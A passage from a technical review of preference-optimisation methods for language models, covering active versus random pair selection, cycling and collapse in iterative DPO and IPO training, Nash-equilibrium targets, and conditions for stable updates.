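For their proposed sampler, the factor is $1+\mu\gamma c_0$. The theorem in the February 2025 version sets $\mu$ between 0 and 1, which makes this factor larger than the one for uniform sampling, although the text describes the bound as smaller. The same $\mu$ multiplies the probability of sampling large-margin pairs, so the sampler as printed draws them less often than uniform sampling does. Allowing $\mu$ above 1, up to $1/\gamma$, would make both the sampler and the bound match the text. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $c_0=-0.98$, the factor is 0.51 under uniform sampling, 0.75 at $\mu=0.5$ and 0.26 at $\mu=1.5$.

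Even with that correction, the result wouldn't show that training reaches a good policy sooner. The slope of the sigmoid at $\epsilon_0/\tau$ is $1+c_0$, so the bound shrinks because the loss is flat where gaps are wide. On a flat part of the loss, the gradient can be small while the reward error is large, as happened under plain sampling. Changing the sampler also changes the loss, so the two bounds apply to different functions. Su and colleagues therefore give little support for selecting pairs with large margins.

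### Random pairs as a baseline

The most direct test of active selection, published in April 2026, had mostly negative results. Oh and colleagues compared their two-stage rule with random selection in online DPO, using the same number of labels. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions only. Each dataset had 10,000 examples, and each run took 625 steps.

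The judges ranged from a weak reward model (DeBERTa) through a strong one (Skywork) and a safety-specific one (Beaver) to three sizes of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured the win rate of each trained model against its fine-tuned starting point, averaged over three seeds. Counting which selection method had the higher average gives:

| Judge | Random higher | Active selection higher |
|---|---|---|
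| DeBERTa | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 models | 6 | 0 |

Random selection had the higher average in 17 of 27 comparisons, but many of the differences are within the spread across seeds, so neither method has a reliable advantage. With GPT-5 models as judges, though, random selection scored higher in every comparison, by 3.4 to 18.7 points.

Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random selection. Where a model supplies the labels, the extra time would be better spent labelling more random pairs. Human labels are slow and expensive enough that an extra three minutes per cycle might not matter, but the selected pairs would still have to be more useful than random ones, and these experiments provide no evidence that they are.

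The rule did seem to protect some models from collapse. Oh and colleagues also measured average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, and in some settings it fell sharply. These are the changes in percentage points, with the spread across seeds:

| Model, data and judge | Random | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver | −9.55 ± 15.90 | 0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
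| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| Gemma-2B, UltraFeedback, Skywork | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

The large spreads suggest that a few runs failed completely while the others were fine. The first random result, for instance, would fit two runs with almost no change and one that lost about 28 points. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the model ended up giving empty responses to all 16 sample prompts, while its win rate rose above 70%. Active selection avoided such failures on harmlessness but not on UltraFeedback. With three seeds per setting, the harmlessness result could be partly luck.

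Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because a pretrained model's own responses are already varied and informative. The choice of rule may also explain the result, since selecting for large margins often yields pairs whose winner the policy already predicts. Their experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because they tested only one rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also didn't report KL divergence, so they could have missed a gain in $J$ like that of Feng and colleagues' best-of-8 runs. They didn't test interpolated sampling, which draws wide-gap pairs without first generating a large pool of candidates.

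## Stability over many rounds of self-generated data

Feng and colleagues compared samplers over a single round of iterative training, with labels constructed to follow a Bradley-Terry model. In a longer loop, each round's policy generates the next round's pairs and sometimes becomes the next reference policy. Chen and colleagues study this loop for general preferences, including cyclic ones that no reward function can reproduce. They find that the policy can cycle forever or put nearly all its probability on one response.

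### A loss whose optimum depends on the sampler

Most of their analysis uses *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023. IPO replaces the oracle reward in the true objective with the chance of beating a response from the sampler $\mu$. For a single prompt, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

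This has the same form as $J$, so the best policy has the same form too:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(b\,P(y\succ\mu)\big),\qquad b=\frac{1}{\beta},$$

where $P(y\succ\mu)$ is the average chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. Because $\mu$ appears in the solution, the sampler changes where training ends as well as how it gets there. Chen and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the KL weight, which is $b$ here. A large $b$ therefore means a weak penalty and a large update.

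The IPO loss on a labelled pair is the squared difference between the pair's log-ratio gap (winner minus loser) and $b/2$. If response $i$ beats response $j$ with probability $p$, the average loss is lowest when the gap ($i$ minus $j$) is $b(p-\tfrac12)$. With three or more responses, these targets usually can't all be met at once. The closed form is the least-squares fit to them, with each pair weighted by how often the sampler draws it.

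Given the same preferences and the same $\beta$, IPO changes the policy less than DPO does. Suppose one of two responses wins 90% of the time, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and $\beta=1$. DPO then raises the probability of the better response to 90%, and IPO raises it to 60%. If the better response always wins, IPO stops at a log-ratio gap of $1/(2\beta)$, whereas DPO keeps increasing the gap without limit.

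The sampler can change which response IPO ranks first. Suppose response 1 beats responses 2 and 3 in 51% of comparisons, and response 2 beats response 3 in 99%. Under uniform sampling, response 2 has an average win rate of 66% and response 1 has 51%, so IPO ranks response 2 first, although response 1 beats it. If the sampler nearly always draws response 1, IPO ranks response 1 first. Chen and colleagues prove that every fixed sampler makes this kind of mistake for some preferences, but that whenever one response beats all others, some sampler avoids the mistake.

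The sampler does not change IPO's ranking of responses when preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that the responses have a consistent order and each beats a lower-ranked response at least as often as it beats any response ranked between them. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy this condition. The sampler still affects how strongly IPO separates the responses. For example, suppose there are three responses with oracle rewards of 2, 1 and −4, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$. If 90% of draws are the bad response and the rest are split evenly between the two good ones, IPO makes the best response only 1.3 times as likely as the second. If 90% of draws are split between the two good responses, it becomes 8 times as likely. Both good responses beat the bad one almost every time, so comparisons with it barely distinguish them. Plain sampling therefore makes IPO separate the good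 responses more sharply as the policy improves and generates fewer bad ones.

### Feeding the policy back into the loop

Chen and colleagues describe each round with two parameters. The share $\lambda$ of on-policy sampling determines how many responses come from the current policy $\pi_t$, with the rest coming from a fixed distribution $\pi_0$:

$$\mu_t=\lambda\,\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_0.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ measures how closely the reference follows the current policy:

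$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}\propto\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the reference never changes, and at $\alpha=1$ each round starts from the latest policy and penalises only new drift. Solving the IPO problem exactly in every round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}(y)\,\exp\!\big(b\,P(y\succ\mu_t)\big).$$

This model assumes unlimited labels, a separate probability for each response, and training to the optimum before the next batch. In practice, training usually stops short of the optimum in each round, which strongly affects stability.

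### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$. We set the margin $a$ to 0.4, so the favourite in each pair wins 90% of the time. The uniform policy over these three responses is a fixed point if the reference policy and $\pi_0$ are also uniform. The values of $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $b$ determine whether the loop returns to this policy after a disturbance.

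If the policy leans towards rock, paper has the highest win rate against its responses. The next round therefore favours paper, which makes scissors the best reply in the round after that. Working through the formula with $\alpha=0.5$, $\lambda=1$ and $b=5$ gives:

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 36.1% | 38.2% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 43.4% | 30.0% |
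| 4 | 22.2% | 34.6% | 43.2% |

The lead moves from rock to paper to scissors, and the policy gets farther from uniform. Close to the fixed point, each round rotates the deviation and multiplies its size by

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2+\frac{a^2b^2\lambda^2}{3}}.$$

The loop oscillates when this factor exceeds 1. With $a=0.4$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, that happens once $b$ exceeds 3.75, which corresponds to a KL weight below 0.27.

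Chen and colleagues also give a condition under which the policy converges from any starting point:

$$\alpha+\frac{b\lambda}{2}\,\|\tilde A\|_2<1,$$

where $\tilde A$ is the matrix of win probabilities minus one half, and $\|\tilde A\|_2$ is the most by which it can stretch a vector. For rock, paper, scissors this equals $\sqrt3\,a\approx0.69$, so convergence is certain for $b$ below about 1.44. Between 1.44 and 3.75, small disturbances die out, but the theorem says nothing about large ones.

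DPO reaches the oscillating regime sooner. Its optimum in each round makes every response's predicted win rate against the sampler equal its true win rate. Near zero the sigmoid has a slope of 1/4, so producing a given change in win rate takes an implicit reward gap four times as large. The corresponding condition is

$$\alpha^2+\frac{16\,a^2b^2\lambda^2}{3}\ge1,$$

and the threshold in the example falls from 3.75 to about 0.94.

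A fixed reference raises these thresholds only slightly. With $\alpha=0$ and $\lambda=1$, DPO starts to oscillate at $b\approx1.08$. At $\beta=0.1$, the value that Feng and colleagues used, $b$ is 10, and fully trained rounds of DPO become unstable when each favourite in a cycle wins just 54.4% of comparisons. IPO becomes unstable only when the favourites win more than 67.3%.

### Collapse onto one response

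Cycles aren't the only danger. With strongly transitive preferences, the policy can become almost deterministic. Setting $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t$ in the update shows the part that the moving reference plays:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\frac{b}{1-\alpha}\,P(y\succ\mu)+\text{constant}.$$

This is the IPO solution for the original reference with a KL weight of $(1-\alpha)\beta$. If the reference follows the policy 90% of the way ($\alpha=0.9$), the KL weight is a tenth of $\beta$. Suppose one of two responses wins 73% of comparisons and $\beta=1$. IPO with a fixed uniform reference gives that response a probability of 56%. This rises to 91% at $\alpha=0.9$ and almost 100% at $\alpha=0.99$. At $\alpha=1$, every round adds the same amount to the log odds, so they grow without bound.

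For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, the effect is even easier to calculate. If the reference policy is replaced after every round, the policy after $t$ fully trained rounds is

$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,t\,r^*(y)/\beta}.$$

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, ten rounds give the same result as one round with a tenth of the KL weight. With a fixed reference, DPO reaches $\pi^*$ in the first round and stays there, because the sampler doesn't change the optimum under Bradley-Terry preferences.

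$\pi^*$ can be nearly deterministic when $\beta$ is small, so concentration alone isn't necessarily a failure. A moving reference is a problem because it weakens the penalty each round, even though no one chose a smaller $\beta$.

Chen and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds with $\alpha<1$, the top response has a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{1}{\exp\!\big(\frac{b\lambda\delta}{2(1-\alpha)}\big)-1}.$$

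Here $\delta$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest gap between neighbouring responses in average win rate against $\pi_0$. They conclude that larger updates, a reference that moves more and more on-policy sampling all promote collapse. The bound supports the first two claims but not the third, because it depends on $\lambda$ through $\lambda(1-\lambda)$. This factor is largest at one half and zero under plain sampling, where the bound becomes useless.

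### Simulations on human ratings

To test the theory on less artificial preferences, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They selected four responses for each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and passed the difference in ratings through a sigmoid to get a preference probability. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences and 118 cyclic ones, and they excluded the rest.

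They then ran the IPO update for 3,000 rounds on each set. In the cyclic sets, the policy's probabilities fluctuated more on average as $\alpha$ or $b\lambda$ increased, although the amount varied greatly from set to set. In the transitive sets, higher values drove the entropy of the final policy to nearly zero. The same patterns appeared in two example sets when they estimated each preference from only five simulated comparisons.

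The DPO simulations gave broadly similar results, with two differences from the simple account. The reference parameter $\alpha$ had little effect on how strongly DPO oscillated, but $b$ and $\lambda$ had a large effect. Raising $\lambda$ alone slightly increased the final entropy for both DPO and IPO. On-policy sampling therefore worsened cycles but not, on average, collapse.

These simulations use human ratings, but each one updates four probabilities with an exact formula instead of training a language model. The cycles result from switching attributes between pairs, so no rater preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The 118 sets show what the loop does when preferences are cyclic, but they don't indicate how often real labellers produce cycles.

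Disagreement between people is one plausible source of intransitive preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a population split evenly into three groups, each with a firm preference about one pair of responses and indifferent about the other two pairs. Overall, the population prefers the second response to the first, the first to the third and the third to the second, each in two thirds of comparisons. Reward models cannot represent this cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that deriving comparisons from scores imposes transitivity on feedback that may lack it.

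In that example, the margin $a$ is one sixth. With plain sampling, a fixed uniform reference and $\beta=0.1$, fully trained rounds of DPO would oscillate, while IPO would converge, but only narrowly.

### An equilibrium as the target

Without a Bradley-Terry model there is no oracle reward, so $J$ is undefined and has no gradient for the loss gradient to align with. Munos and colleagues instead propose targeting a *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that their response beats the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policies. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third.

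This target also changes smoothly with the population. If the three groups in the example differ slightly in size, the equilibrium stays close to one third for each response. Maximising a fitted reward without a KL penalty would put all the probability on one response, and a small change in group sizes could move it to another.

Their method, Nash-MD, draws one response from the current policy and the other from a geometric mixture,

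$$\pi_\theta^{1-\kappa}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\kappa},$$

normalised, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. It treats the chance that the first response wins as a reward and updates the policy by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The "MD" stands for mirror descent, the optimisation method behind the mixture. Munos and colleagues report that, for policies with a separate probability for each response, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the KL-regularised game. Many other game-solving algorithms guarantee this only for an average over past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a language model.

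Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, connect this game with IPO. Under plain sampling, online IPO can come to rest only where

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(b\,P(y\succ\pi)\big),$$

so the policy is the best reply to itself, which makes it the equilibrium of the regularised game. It is also the fixed point of Chen and colleagues' loop at $\alpha=0$ and $\lambda=1$. The loop that circles in rock, paper, scissors therefore circles the right answer, and overshoots it because each round jumps all the way to the best reply to the previous policy.

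IPO-MD uses the IPO loss and draws both responses from Nash-MD's mixture, which changes the policy that training converges to. Calandriello and colleagues show that, at convergence, the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a KL weight of $\beta/(1-\kappa)$, while the trained policy is the best reply to that mixture. At $\kappa=0.25$, this weight is a third higher than $\beta$. A developer who wants the equilibrium policy would have to keep mixing the reference policy into the trained one after training.

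Calandriello and colleagues tested these methods on news summaries with a 770-million-parameter model, sampling the mixture token by token. They trained each method with three seeds and used PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO beat IPO-MD in 51.5% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the mixture made no measurable difference. Online IPO beat online DPO in 60.8% of comparisons, and IPO-MD beat online DPO in 60.0%, so the loss mattered more than the sampler in this experiment. But it is a poor test of stability, because they compared the best checkpoint of each method, which would hide any later oscillation.

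### What carries over to PILAF

None of Chen and colleagues' theorems covers PILAF directly. Their method draws both responses from a single mixture, formed by adding probabilities from the current policy and a fixed distribution. (They cite IPO-MD as a precedent, although its mixture is geometric.) PILAF mixes geometrically and draws the two responses in a tilted pair from different distributions. It also keeps the reference fixed, which corresponds to $\alpha=0$.

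Additive mixing preserves rare responses much better than PILAF does. If a response has a probability of 0.1 under the reference policy and one in a million under the current policy, drawing 10% of responses from the reference raises its overall probability to at least 1%. PILAF's downward-tilted policy at $\beta=0.1$ raises its weight only to about three in a million, before normalisation, so PILAF is not a substitute for off-policy data.

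The samplers also differ in how they affect cycles. Suppose the reference and fixed distributions are uniform and the current policy deviates slightly from uniform. A first-order calculation gives the share of that deviation that reaches the sampled pairs:

| Sampler | Distribution of the responses | Share of the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $\pi_\theta$ for both | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | $\lambda\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\pi_0$ for both | $\lambda$ |
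| IPO-MD | $\pi_\theta^{1-\kappa}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\kappa}$ for both | $1-\kappa$ |
| PILAF, tilted pairs | $\pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta}$ and $\pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$ | 1 |

PILAF's two tilts multiply the deviation by $1+\beta$ and $1-\beta$, which average to 1, so PILAF has the same oscillation threshold as plain sampling near the balanced policy. Interpolating towards the reference dampens cycles only if it is applied to both responses, as in IPO-MD.

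Feng and colleagues' results don't show whether PILAF stays stable over many rounds. Their labels could not contain cycles, and the run that started from an overfitted policy tested recovery from a distant starting point. The calculation also doesn't imply that online PILAF would oscillate, because the calculation applies to rounds trained to their optimum.

### Steadying the loop

Keeping the reference fixed prevents the KL penalty from weakening over the rounds. This is the most important safeguard against collapse, but it does little to prevent cycles when $\beta$ is small.

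Mixing in off-policy data helps prevent cycles, but it may take a lot. With DPO at $\beta=0.1$, a fixed reference and a margin of one sixth, the on-policy share has to stay below 26% for fully trained rounds to settle. That would give up much of the fresh data that makes online training attractive. When preferences don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, off-policy data also changes the policy that training reaches.

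Smaller updates are possible in two ways. Raising $\beta$ reduces the step but also keeps the final policy closer to the reference. Alternatively, a developer can refresh the pairs before a round reaches its optimum. Suppose each round moves the log ratios only a fraction $s$ of the way there. For IPO with a fixed reference, this is the same as Chen and colleagues' update with $\alpha=1-s$ and $b$ replaced by $sb$. (A moving reference is harmless in this case because the smaller $b$ compensates for it.) Under plain sampling, small disturbances in rock, paper, scissors then die out if

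$$s<\frac{2}{1+a^2b^2/3}\ \text{ for IPO},\qquad s<\frac{2}{1+16\,a^2b^2/3}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of one sixth, DPO settles if each round covers less than about 13% of the distance. For any margin and $\beta$, some positive $s$ is small enough for DPO to settle, and the fixed point stays the same. In this model, online DPO with small steps is therefore more stable than iterative DPO with fully trained rounds, even though all of its pairs come from the current policy. The calculation is local and ignores noise and shared parameters, so a real run would need monitoring. A developer could track the entropy of the responses and compare each new policy with several earlier ones, since a policy that beats its predecessor but loses to an older version may be cycling.
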